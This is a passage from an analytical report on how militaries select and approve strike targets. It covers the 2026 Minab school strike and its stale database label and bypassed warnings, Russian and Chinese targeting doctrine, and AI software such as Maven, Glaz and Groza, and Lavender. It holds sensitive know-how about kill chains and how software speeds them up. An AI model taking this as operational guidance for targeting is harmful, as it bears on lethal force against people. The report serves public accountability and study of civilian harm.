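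Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during missions and a review of how crews check for civilians before a strike. In August 2022 the Pentagon took up these ideas in its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Khan reports that the plan called for a new system to reduce confirmation bias and misidentification, training on cognitive bias, cells to assess civilian harm and more ways to respond to victims. It also provided for "red teams" to challenge the assumptions behind a proposed strike, and for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and advise commands. Congress wrote the centre into law that December, and the Pentagon issued a department-wide instruction a year later. As of January 2023, none of Ahmadi's surviving relatives had received any money from the US government.

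The plan dealt with the right problem, because a red team at the strike cell could have asked what an aid worker's day looks like from the air. But it needed trained people in operations centres at all hours. According to news reports in March 2025, the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, was moving to close the centre and the policy office that oversaw the plan. The department can't formally abolish the centre without Congress, but it can take away the staff, and the rule that somebody must challenge an identification will have little effect if a command no longer has anyone free to do it.

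## What went wrong in the planned strike on the school at Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Unlike the strikes at Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul, this attack was planned. The building was on a US target list, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), and one person familiar with the strike said that officials had approved it as a factory.

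The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence against it is strong. Experts identified missile fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, and Airwars (2026) notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Human Rights Watch (2026) judged that accurate guided weapons hit the school, not stray ones. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. He also called the site "an active IRGC base". (The IRGC is Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.)

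The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, so nearly everything publicly known about decisions inside the military comes from people who spoke anonymously to journalists.

### How many people died?

Iranian state media have given several totals. The highest is in Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| Who counted | When | Deaths | Children among them |
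|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, quoted by the Washington Post | March | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Minab's prosecutor | April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen | July | 182 | 168 |
| Airwars | October | 157 to 168 | 123 to 125 |

Airwars' count is the most useful because its researchers identified at least 157 of the dead by name and looked for independent sources for the names officials gave. The prosecutor's total, which includes a six-month fetus, replaced an earlier official total of 168. Someone may have reached the figure of 182 by mistaking that earlier total for the number of children and adding 14 adults. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission also arrived at 157.

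### The morning of the strike

According to Amnesty International (2026), US officials said the bombing of Iran began at about 9.45 am local time. The provincial governor put the attack on the school at 10.45, but a teacher and several parents put it at about 11.20. One mother said the school had phoned at 11.08 to ask her to collect her child. If the later time is right, the strike came more than an hour and a half after the campaign began, and anyone watching the school shortly before the strike could have seen families arriving at the gate, but a Tomahawk missile has no crew who could have noticed them.

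At least two missiles hit the school and the pharmacy beside it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, asks whether anybody reassessed the target after the first explosion. One father remembered five or ten seconds between blasts and a teacher remembered less than a minute, which is too short for a damage analyst to report. But in other accounts, the head teacher moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned parents before the second missile hit, which suggests a longer gap. The launch times would settle whether there was time to reassess.

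### How the old label survived

The evidence for the building's history is much better than the evidence for what happened to its file.

| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Until about 2013 | The building stands inside an IRGC naval base | Satellite images |
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall separates it from the base, and it gets its own entrances | Satellite images |
| 2017 to 2018 | A play area and brightly coloured walls are visible from above | Satellite images |
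| 2019 | An intelligence analyst notes that the site has changed | Anonymous accounts |
| 2019 to 2026 | Staff review the site several times and keep it as a military target | Anonymous accounts |
| Shortly before the war | Senior commanders bypass warnings that the intelligence on many targets is out of date | Anonymous accounts |
| Before the strike | Central Command officers produce coordinates from outdated data | Anonymous accounts of a preliminary inquiry |

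Journalists found the school using public information. According to Airwars, Reuters found its website, with photographs of girls in class, and an entry in a local business directory.

The label in the military's file is less certain. One Washington Post source said "factory", while another knew of an arms depot in the same area. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and Just Security says the data still labelled the building as part of the military installation. With any of these labels, the casualty estimate could have left out the pupils, just as the estimate for the invented depot left out the aid workers asleep in the repair hall. With a correct file, planners would have faced the other problem in the depot example, a lawful target with a protected building on the other side of the wall.

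The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that an analyst had noticed the change but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

Senator Tim Kaine wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target (Kaine 2026). A note in a separate tool would not count as asking the record's owner to correct the record. One person told the Washington Post that the owner was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff.

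The age of the imagery explains less of what went wrong than it seems to. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, but a clear image from 2019 would have shown the wall, the separate entrances and the play area. Perhaps the image was poor, or perhaps reviewers took the building's function from the written record and used the image only to confirm that the building was still there. In the second case, a newer image would not have helped unless someone had also asked what the building was for.

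### The warnings and the approval

Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

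If these accounts are correct, the safeguard against old intelligence worked and people overrode it. But the reported warnings were about the age of the information, and none of these sources claims that a commander knew the building was a school. The commanders seem to have accepted a general risk across many targets without finding out which targets were wrong.

They could argue that they had no time for full vetting. The software reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Vetting those in batches of twenty would take fifty votes by the intelligence agencies. At the urgent pace of 48 hours per vote, holding them one after another would take a hundred days.

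A simpler check, looking at a recent image of each target, would have been quick. If each took ten minutes, 21 analysts could have checked all 1,000 targets in one eight-hour day. They would probably have noticed a playground, though they might have missed that a command post had moved out of an ordinary office block.

It is not publicly known who approved the school as a target. A former senior defense official told the Washington Post that approval usually rests with a three-star commander, after a legal review. It is also unclear whether Central Command used the optional vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. But vetting might not have saved the school if the agencies had checked the file against the same outdated record.

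Just Security places the failure in phase 2, target development, and points out that a lawyer who relied on the DIA's label would not have found the mistake. That seems right about the label, but the bypassed warnings would be a separate failure, because in that case commanders were deciding how much risk to accept.

Just Security argues that failing to verify the building's use was itself a violation, but that a war crime normally requires intent, which a database mistake does not show. It leaves open whether commanders who had specific warning of the error should be judged differently. According to EconoTimes, the UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A warning that thousands of records are old gives commanders reason to suspect errors but doesn't tell them which records are wrong, so the dispute, like the one over Kunduz, is partly about recklessness.

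### Did the Maven software contribute?

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and proposing targets. Early accounts attributed the strike to human error. According to Just Security, officials considered an AI error unlikely. A former senior defense official told the Washington Post that the site had probably been on a target list already, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades.

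A different account appeared in September. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the unreleased review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, responded that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person could still have relied too much on Maven's recommendation.

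To show that AI made no difference, the Pentagon would have to establish that the wrong label predated Maven's recommendation and that officers would have been just as likely to approve the site without the software. The first seems likely if an analyst questioned the label in 2019. The second has some indirect support, because American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes ten or twenty years old, so stale records were already a problem before the Iran campaign.

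The overreliance account needs evidence that reviewers skipped or shortened a check because the target came from Maven, and that the check would have revealed the school. Useful records would include how long each reviewer spent on the entry, and whether the screen displayed the date of the imagery and the warning about its age. Investigators could also compare rejection rates. If reviewers rejected 5% of the targets that analysts had proposed by hand but only 1% of equally doubtful ones from Maven, that would be good evidence that they trusted Maven too much.

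Maven could also have contributed even if nobody trusted it too much. If it produced targets faster than analysts could check them, commanders would have had to hold targets back or strike some without a new review. One person told the Washington Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command. The commanders' reported motive was expediency, which fits this explanation better than it fits blind faith in software. This explanation would still need proof that the overload came from Maven and not simply from the order to start a large war quickly.

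These explanations are compatible. Just Security suggests that software may have passed on the old classification and made it look like the result of careful analysis. The public evidence best supports the outdated record as the cause of the mistake. The claim about AI is plausible, but it rests on anonymous descriptions of a document that outsiders have not seen.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and flag differences for a person to review. This check would probably have flagged the school, which had its own directory entry. But commanders had reportedly just bypassed a set of warnings, and they might have bypassed this one too.

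### The delayed review

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. According to Cohen, staff finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible.

The third stage, in which DIA analysts usually examine all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called the delay unprecedented for such a notable strike. They also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews with people involved, though these might have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

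A US official gave CNN another explanation. The investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage because the agencies that would normally do the work might have contributed to the error. The findings reached Central Command in April, and the official said further delay was necessary because the failures went back years.

This is a good reason to keep the DIA from judging its own record, but a weaker one for delaying a search for other outdated targets, which did not require deciding who was to blame. Central Command had already hit 5,500 targets by 11 March.

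Cohen's sources suspected a political motive. In 2025, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. The suspicion is unproven, but the process has a weakness if leaders can decide not to order an assessment that might embarrass them.

Cooper's other evidence to Congress also deserves some caution. He said he and his staff had spent a weekend checking 39 incidents reported by The New York Times, and that only Minab matched a US strike. Such a check can rule out a US strike only if the strike logs are complete, and US logs were incomplete in the war against Islamic State.

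In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has released them since.

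### Belgrade, 1999, and the value of planning time

A planned strike had gone wrong in a similar way 27 years earlier. On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement office a few hundred metres away. Just Security mentions an outdated map. In a fuller account to Congress that July, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said an officer had estimated the office's position from street numbers, a method much too rough for aiming bombs. The databases that should have exposed the error did not have the embassy's current location, and nobody who reviewed the target noticed either problem.

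The Belgrade planners knew the function of their intended target but had the wrong location for it. The mistake at Minab was apparently about the site's function, not its location. Someone in the intelligence agencies had doubts before each attack, but both went ahead.

More people review a planned strike than a hurried one, but how much judgment they add depends on whether they look at anything new. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing that a building is a school. If five reviewers each study fresh evidence independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five rely on the same old record, a mistake that the first misses will probably get past the other four too, so the chance that all five miss it stays close to 1 in 5.

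Long preparation can add errors. If 1% of the buildings on a list of 1,000 targets change use each year and nobody updates the files, about 96 entries will be wrong after ten years. At Minab, the military had years to learn that the building was a school, and one more look shortly before launch would have been more useful than all the earlier reviews in which reviewers repeated the old label.

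## How do Russian and Chinese targeting place human judgment differently?

Much of American targeting doctrine is public, at least in older editions, but Russia keeps its current combat regulations secret. McDermott and Bartles (2020), in *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control*, therefore reconstructed the Russian system from journals, training materials and conversations with officers. The war in Ukraine has since shown how Russian forces behave in practice. China last fought a war in 1979, so analysts must judge its forces by their doctrine, training and exercises, as RAND (2025) points out.

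### The Soviet origins of the Russian system

In the 1980s, Soviet theorists expected accurate long-range weapons to break up the battlefield and force units to scatter. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, thought American projects such as Assault Breaker would change the character of combat if they worked.

The Soviet Union responded by developing two "complexes", each linking sensors, a command centre and weapons. Grau and Bartles explain in *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age* (2018) that the reconnaissance-strike complex used missiles and aircraft against distant targets, while the reconnaissance-fire complex used artillery against nearer ones. Both were meant to destroy high-value targets almost as soon as a sensor found them. The Soviet Union collapsed before finishing either, and Russia later revived both.

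In Russian military thought, the level of command responsible for a target depends on how far it is behind the enemy's front line. Brigades and divisions lead the fight up to 40 kilometres, corps and armies up to 200, and a larger grouping of forces beyond that, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) in *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike*. Under American rules, a decision goes to a higher level of command when the expected civilian harm or political risk is greater. Under the Russian scheme, if the invented depot were 60 kilometres behind the front, it would be a target for a corps or army regardless of who was in the clinic next door, although other Russian rules may also apply.

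The trade publisher Mönch compared reconnaissance-fire to dynamic targeting and reconnaissance-strike to deliberate targeting. The comparison only partly works, because the Western terms describe timing and planning, while the Russian ones describe depth and weapons. The two Russian complexes also overlap more than they used to. In 2023, a Lancet loitering munition, which Russia uses mainly against artillery, hit a fighter aircraft at an airfield more than 65 kilometres behind the front.

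### The commander's decision and the calculated norm

An American commander gives guidance, and the staff develop options. According to McDermott and Bartles, a Russian commander personally develops the plan, including which enemy elements to destroy, with what and in what order. The staff then check the plan mathematically, using charts from a higher level, possibly the General Staff. They compare the two sides' strength, adjusting for factors such as training, terrain and morale.

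This requires few people. Boyer and Battersby (2025) report in *Differences in Russian Military Planning Underscore Importance of “Thinking Red”* that a Russian motorised rifle regiment has five people in its operations section, while an American Stryker brigade has 56. Units below the regiment don't do these calculations and instead carry out rehearsed drills.

Norms also set the volume and timing of artillery fire for a given mission, according to *ATP 7-100.1, Russian Tactics* (2025), from the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command. In a hypothetical case, a table calls for 240 shells to suppress a mortar battery. Eighteen guns each firing four shells a minute would need 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Whoever wrote the table has already decided how much fire is enough, so the officer in charge does not have to.

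American weaponeers also use tables and models, but someone chooses the required probability of damage for each target. A fixed norm sets that probability in advance for every mortar battery. This is quick and consistent, but the calculation omits people living around the mortars, so somebody would have to consider them separately.

Massed fire also reduces the need to know exactly where a target is. Grau and Bartles observe that precise target information is useful but unnecessary for several of the Russian artillery's area bombardment missions. In 2022, a journalist in Ukraine saw a rocket battery fire 480 rockets at one position. When a force fires on that scale, identifying the right building matters less than deciding whether anything else in the area should be spared.

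The Russian method depends heavily on the commander. McDermott and Bartles note that a strong American staff can make up for a weak commander by offering good options, and that a Russian staff cannot do this in the same way. Russian staff officers could report that the plan needed more shells, but they would probably find it harder to object to the target itself than an American validating officer or coordination board would, because their commander had chosen it.

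### Who controls the long-range strikes?

Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, McDermott and Bartles wrote that regional commanders, not the General Staff, controlled most forces in combat, with exceptions including the Strategic Rocket Forces and airborne troops. They also described the president as closely involved. General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, said of the campaign in Syria that Vladimir Putin "identifies the targets, the objectives". The Russian word *tsel* means both "target" and "aim", so Gerasimov may have meant that Putin set the goals, not that he chose individual targets.

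In early 2022, Russia planned long-range strikes on Ukrainian air defences through a slow central process. Target data went to the strategic command in Moscow and then to the military districts (regional commands) to be added to a 24-hour strike plan. A mobile missile battery could easily move in that time.

The choice of targets was also scattered. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans estimate that after Russia withdrew from around Kyiv that spring, about 30% of the strikes hit rail hubs, 25% hit military sites such as depots and 15% hit fuel storage. They estimate that most of the rest hit places in cities with no observable military role, but warn that the data on this point are unreliable because both sides used urban terrain.

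After General Sergey Surovikin took command in October 2022, about 70% of the strike campaign targeted the energy grid. The change may have involved a joint planning centre linking Moscow with the forces in the field, but Kaushal and Cranny-Evans infer the centre's existence from Ukrainian accusations against Russian officers. Unified command made the campaign more focused but not obviously quicker to plan. Between 2023 and 2025, waves of strikes were typically four to eight days apart.

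Each wave now lasts longer. In 2024, an average of 3.6 drone strikes followed a missile strike in the same area; by 2026 the average was seven. If planners schedule the drones beforehand, they are deciding to attack again before anyone has assessed the first strike. But the drones may come second simply because aircraft can launch missiles sooner than ground crews can set up drones.

### From detection to impact

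Reported times for Russian artillery strikes vary enormously:

| When | Time from detection to strike | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Ukraine, 2014–15 | Minutes | Outside studies of the fighting |
| Exercises in the Urals, by 2018 | 3 to 4 minutes | Russian reports |
| General claim, by 2018 | 10 seconds | A Russian general |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Often hours, sometimes much less | Accounts from both sides |
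| Ukraine, by 2025, with new software | A few minutes | A study of Russian sources |

The ten-second figure cannot include the shell's flight time at ordinary artillery ranges. Even without air resistance, a shell fired at 800 metres a second needs more than 12 seconds to travel 10 kilometres. The general may have meant only the time needed to pass on the data.

*Adaptation Under Fire*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, reports delays of up to four hours in 2022. Russia had too few drones and only six suitable satellites, communications broke down, and units were unsure who was responsible for which area. Strelets, a network of rugged computers, was supposed to pass data automatically from sensors to weapons, but Battersby (2024) found that Russian units in Ukraine rarely used it because they lacked trained people. Some strikes were still fast. One Ukrainian battery came under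 drone-directed fire while still getting into position.

Much of the human work in this process involved no judgment about the target, and some people only relayed coordinates. Grau and Bartles wrote in 2018 that drone operators worked out the coordinates and passed them to observers in reconnaissance vehicles, who passed them to the officers controlling the guns.

Newer software removes much of that relaying. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two programs, Glaz and Groza. The drone operator puts a crosshair on an object and clicks once. Glaz extracts the coordinates and sends them to a teammate's tablet, where Groza calculates the aiming settings for the guns. A fire direction officer sends these to the gun crews. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza calculates the correction.

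The software doesn't decide whether the object is a lawful target. But CSIS doesn't say whether the fire direction officer sees the drone's video. If the officer sees only a symbol on a map, the operator who clicks on the object may be the only person who identifies it.

### Drones and delegation since 2024

Drones have given lower-level units longer-range, more accurate weapons. Sandboxx's *NATO can't ignore the Russian military's faster, more dangerous kill chain* quotes 2023 research by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, who found several drones at a time directly supporting "commanders authorised to apply fires". CEPA suggested that Russia might also have attached Iskander ballistic missile battalions to armies' artillery brigades, which would let lower-level commanders order long-range strikes. It inferred this from how often and how quickly Russia was using the missiles.

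LostArmour, a pro-Russian website, recorded about 1,800 uses of the Lancet in 2024, twice as many as in the previous two years together. According to CSIS, a senior officer in Russia's drone forces later said that unmanned systems carried out up to 80% of fire missions and that Russian forces struck about 300 targets a day. A crew with an attack drone can find, identify and hit a vehicle itself, jobs that Russian artillery used to divide among several people.

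The Rubicon Centre, an elite Russian drone unit, mainly targets Ukrainian drone crews, radars, jamming and communications equipment, and supply routes at the front. It has unusual freedom to develop its own tactics, but this does not show that its crews may attack whatever they choose. McDermott and Bartles found before the war that junior Russian commanders had little or no concept of "commander's intent", the Western practice of stating a purpose and letting subordinates decide how to achieve it. Drones seem to have let more soldiers identify and strike targets without giving as many of them the freedom to depart from orders.

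In mid-2025 the Russian defence ministry began building a database of the losses its drones inflict. The database links each operator's video to a personal number, so instructors can track the operator's performance and developers can train AI on the footage. An investigator could use the same records to reconstruct a mistaken strike, but the purposes CSIS reports are analysing losses, training crews and improving software.

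Under Russian doctrine, AI is supposed to process sensor data, make forecasts and recommend actions, while the commander decides. Russian specialists consider image recognition much more mature than software for analysing text, so AI is likely to affect target identification before it affects written orders and plans.

### China's theory of the enemy as a system

The central Chinese idea is system-destruction warfare, in which a force wins by making the enemy's forces unable to work together, without having to destroy most of them. TRADOC (2025) lists the five systems the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to disable: command, firepower strike, information, intelligence and support. In lecture slides from 2026, Wuthnow describes the expected result as an enemy that "loses the will and ability to resist". *Less Attrition, More Precision*, in The National Interest, quotes the researcher Jeffrey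 Engstrom as saying that disabling key capabilities, weapons or units may be enough.

Suppose an enemy air defence force has twelve missile launchers, four radars and one command post. One successful strike on the command post disables all twelve launchers if they can't fire without it, but achieves much less if each launcher can also work directly with a radar. The important human judgment is therefore about how the parts depend on one another, and analysts can make it years before a war.

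American planners use target system analysis to look for critical points in much the same way. The Chinese theory differs mainly in making this search the basis for winning the whole war. A site's importance to the enemy is also a poor guide to how many civilians rely on it. For example, a telephone exchange might connect both an air defence headquarters and a hospital.

China would put these choices into practice in a joint firepower strike campaign. Missile, air, naval and ground forces would attack selected targets together, either as a separate campaign or to prepare for a blockade or landing. TRADOC discusses this campaign alongside campaigns to dominate information and the sea. It is unclear how much of this China could do. In RAND's main study of system-destruction warfare, Engstrom (2018) warned that many of the capabilities described were still aspirations.

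The PLA serves the Communist Party, whose Central Military Commission stands above the regional theatre commands. In most units the commander shares authority with a political commissar, and a party committee makes the major decisions. The committee could approve a campaign plan or a list of targets in advance, but it would hardly have time to meet about a missile launcher that will leave in twelve minutes. Somebody would need delegated authority for fast strikes, and it isn't clear who that would be.

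### AI in Chinese writing on targeting

Welch, Broyles and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation CNA, examined how analysts with links to China's military and security institutions write about the steps from finding a target to striking it. The analysts present this sequence as an American idea and want China to complete it faster than the United States does. Almost half of the articles examined reported government or military funding.

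Their work covers three ways of connecting sensors to weapons. A kill chain is one sequence of steps, and a kill web offers several routes to the same result. A kill mesh has so many routes that algorithms must choose among them, which makes it harder to break but less predictable.

For example, five sensors, four command posts and six weapons could be combined into 120 routes to a target. Nobody could compare them all in a few minutes, but a commander could still choose the target and set limits on the weapons. Without such limits, an officer who approved a strike before the algorithm picked a weapon wouldn't know which casualty estimate applied, because the estimates depend on the weapon.

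The Chinese researchers mostly describe AI as helping commanders with tasks such as combining data, allocating weapons and planning operations. They also hope for future webs that are "self-organized". These aims can conflict. A commander who chooses among three plans from the software still makes a decision, but the software has already filtered out all the others.

Most of this research is conceptual. Welch and colleagues found no detailed account of the PLA using kill webs in operations, only simulations and a brief official statement about improving kill chains in exercises. They caution that such details would probably be secret, and that statements by American officials suggest China has made more progress than its publications show.

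### Five points of comparison

The table compares procedures, not how well anybody follows them. "Unclear" means that the studies discussed above do not settle the point.

| Question | US and NATO | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects targets? | Analysts and component commands propose them; the joint commander approves | The commander names them in the plan; drone crews find many of the nearer ones | Theory favours key points in enemy systems; who makes the final choice is unclear |
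| Who validates them? | A designated officer or board, in the US usually after intelligence agencies vote | Staff check the plan's calculations; whether anyone checks each target separately is unclear | Unclear |
| What legal review is written down? | A legal adviser's recommendation on the target | Unclear | Unclear |
| How far down does authority go? | Higher when expected harm is greater, lower when time is short | Brigades and divisions near the front, higher commands for deeper targets | Unclear below the theatre commands |
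| How do staff estimate civilian harm? | The US has a five-level method, with exceptions for some weapons | Unclear | Unclear |

The gaps in the Russian and Chinese columns aren't evidence that these checks are absent, because the sources studied other subjects. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans studied how well Russian strikes work, and Welch and colleagues studied research on sensors, networks and weapons. Russia and China have both joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that requires precautions in attack and legal advisers for commanders when necessary, but the United States has not. Comparing treaty commitments would therefore favour Russia and China, while comparing published procedures favours the United States. Neither comparison shows what staff do before a strike.

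The evidence about conduct is also uneven. American commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school at Minab, even though the United States has the most detailed public rules. Part of Russian theory points towards civilian damage. One Russian school of thought, which includes Makhmut Gareev and Vladimir Slipchenko, treats long-range strikes mainly as a way to defeat a society rather than its army, so it sees economic damage as an aim and not a side effect to be minimised. It drew partly on American campaigns and claimed that US bombing had destroyed 85% of Iraq's economic potential. There is no recent Chinese campaign to compare with the American or Russian record.

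### Does looser procedure make targeting faster?

There is some evidence that where human judgment sits affects the speed of targeting. The better evidence is from 2022, when sending decisions through Moscow added a level of command and slowed strikes on mobile air defences. McDermott and Bartles also report that Russian planners hoped to produce a brigade's battle plan in under six hours, compared with the eight they thought the most advanced foreign armies needed. But this was a goal for planning a battle, not a measured time for approving a strike.

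Most of the other delays that year had little to do with careful review. In the earlier launcher example, checks and approval took five minutes. If a strike takes three hours because radios fail and operators copy coordinates by hand, cutting those five minutes shortens it by less than 3%. Glaz and Groza saved far more time by sending and calculating data automatically, which did not require a lower standard for identifying targets.

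Speed also did not help much when the choice of target was poor. In 2022 Russian forces fired three ballistic missiles at one reconnaissance platoon and an Iskander at a single howitzer. Russia had made only 56 Kh-101 cruise missiles the previous year, so it could not easily replace its best long-range weapons. A delay for review might have been worthwhile if it had saved such missiles for more important targets.

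Checks take up a larger share of the targeting sequence as the other steps get faster. If software and nearby drones cut the whole sequence to eight minutes, the same five minutes of checks would take up more than 60% of it. Russia's delays in 2022 are therefore weak evidence that looser rules bring speed, but an army that has already fixed its communications could save a lot of time by dropping the checks. It would also lose what may be its last chance to identify a fuel tanker mistaken for a launcher.

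## Which targeting decisions does AI software speed up or take over?

The main American system, the Maven Smart System, covers much more of the targeting cycle than Russia's Glaz and Groza. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to detect objects in drone video using computer vision. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. Palantir's software now shows the detections on a map alongside satellite images, radar signals and the positions of friendly forces, and staff can plan and order a strike from the same screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

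### From detection to approved strike

Suppose the staff in the launcher example had Maven, and it worked as it does in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them. A computer vision model scans the drone's video and puts a yellow box around the long vehicle in the field. An analyst reviews the label, and somebody selects the box and makes it a target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described this step as "left click, right click, left click" in a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*. The vehicle then appears on a board with columns for deliberate targets, dynamic targets, strikes under way and completed strikes, according to a summary on the website Flecto.

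Next, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could reach the field. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on video. Stanley said staff used to need eight or nine systems for this and moved detections between them by hand. Maven could therefore help staff find an aircraft and pass on coordinates faster, but a lawyer would still need about as long as before to think about the farmhouse.

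In this sequence, a person acts at least three times after the analyst's review: to turn the detection into a target, to choose the weapon and to order the strike. Different people can take these steps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) explains that the version the US Army helped develop sends a request through the chain of command for approval and shows users different data according to their role. An officer still needs engagement authority, which the software doesn't supply.

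The officer sees a box labeled "launcher", a map and a ranked list of options. The box would look the same if the software had mislabeled a fuel tanker. The officer can open the video to check, but will probably already expect to see a launcher.

AI software could reduce the number of human steps in targeting. Rozouvan spoke to Palantir representatives in May 2026 and reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that the company can automate parts of the process so that a person approves the target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved the target data and passed it on from a phone or tablet. If the software chooses the weapon after that approval, the soldier would approve the target without knowing which casualty estimate applied, as would an officer using a Chinese kill mesh.

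### What the software does in each phase

| Phase | What the software does | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Summarises intelligence and answers questions about the situation | What the campaign is for and how much risk is acceptable |
| 2. Target development | Detects and labels objects, builds target lists and ranks them | Whether the label is right, and whether the target is lawful and worth striking |
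| 3. Capabilities analysis | Suggests weapons and ranks the units that could use them | What effect to seek, and whether the expected harm is acceptable |
| 4. Decision and assignment | Drafts possible courses of action | Which targets and plans to approve |
| 5. Execution | Passes orders and target data to units and shows live video | Whether to go ahead and when to stop |
| 6. Assessment | Stores and reviews damage reports, and proposes new targets | What the damage means and whether to strike again |

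The software has changed phase 2 the most. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how users can ask for a list of, say, missile batteries or communications sites and have the system rank them by strategic importance. Someone first has to turn the commander's guidance into terms the software can use. If the list has 300 entries, the commander may study the first 30 and trust the order of the rest. The coordination board was also tempted to do this with lists that people drafted, but its members could at least ask the drafter why a depot ranked above a bridge.

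Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, process much of the text. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that Maven can search large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said language models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections, according to CSIS. Summaries need to be accurate as well as fast. At Uruzgan, a pilot changed "children" to "possible children" while passing on a report, and a program that drops or adds a word of doubt could change the meaning for every reader at once.

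Until this year the language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over contract terms, including a restriction on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Staff who had learned what kinds of mistakes Claude makes may have to learn this again for its replacement.

In phase 5, the software mostly moves data. The Department of War reports that in one recent exercise a rocket artillery unit received target data through Maven while practising rapid loading and deployment from a transport aircraft. In phase 6, according to Klare, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. This could shorten the delay between a strike and learning its results, but early damage reports are often wrong. If the first report on the depot missed that the crane was wrecked, the software might propose bombing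 the hall again before anyone had more accurate information.

### Israel's target banks

Israel's systems do more of their work before the fighting. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the London defence think tank RUSI, describes systems that "bank" targets ahead of a conflict, using AI-enabled databases to track and update thousands of them. A target bank is much like the American target lists for contingency plans, but differs in two important ways: how targets are added and who looks at them before a strike.

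The most detailed public account concerns software that marks people as targets. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

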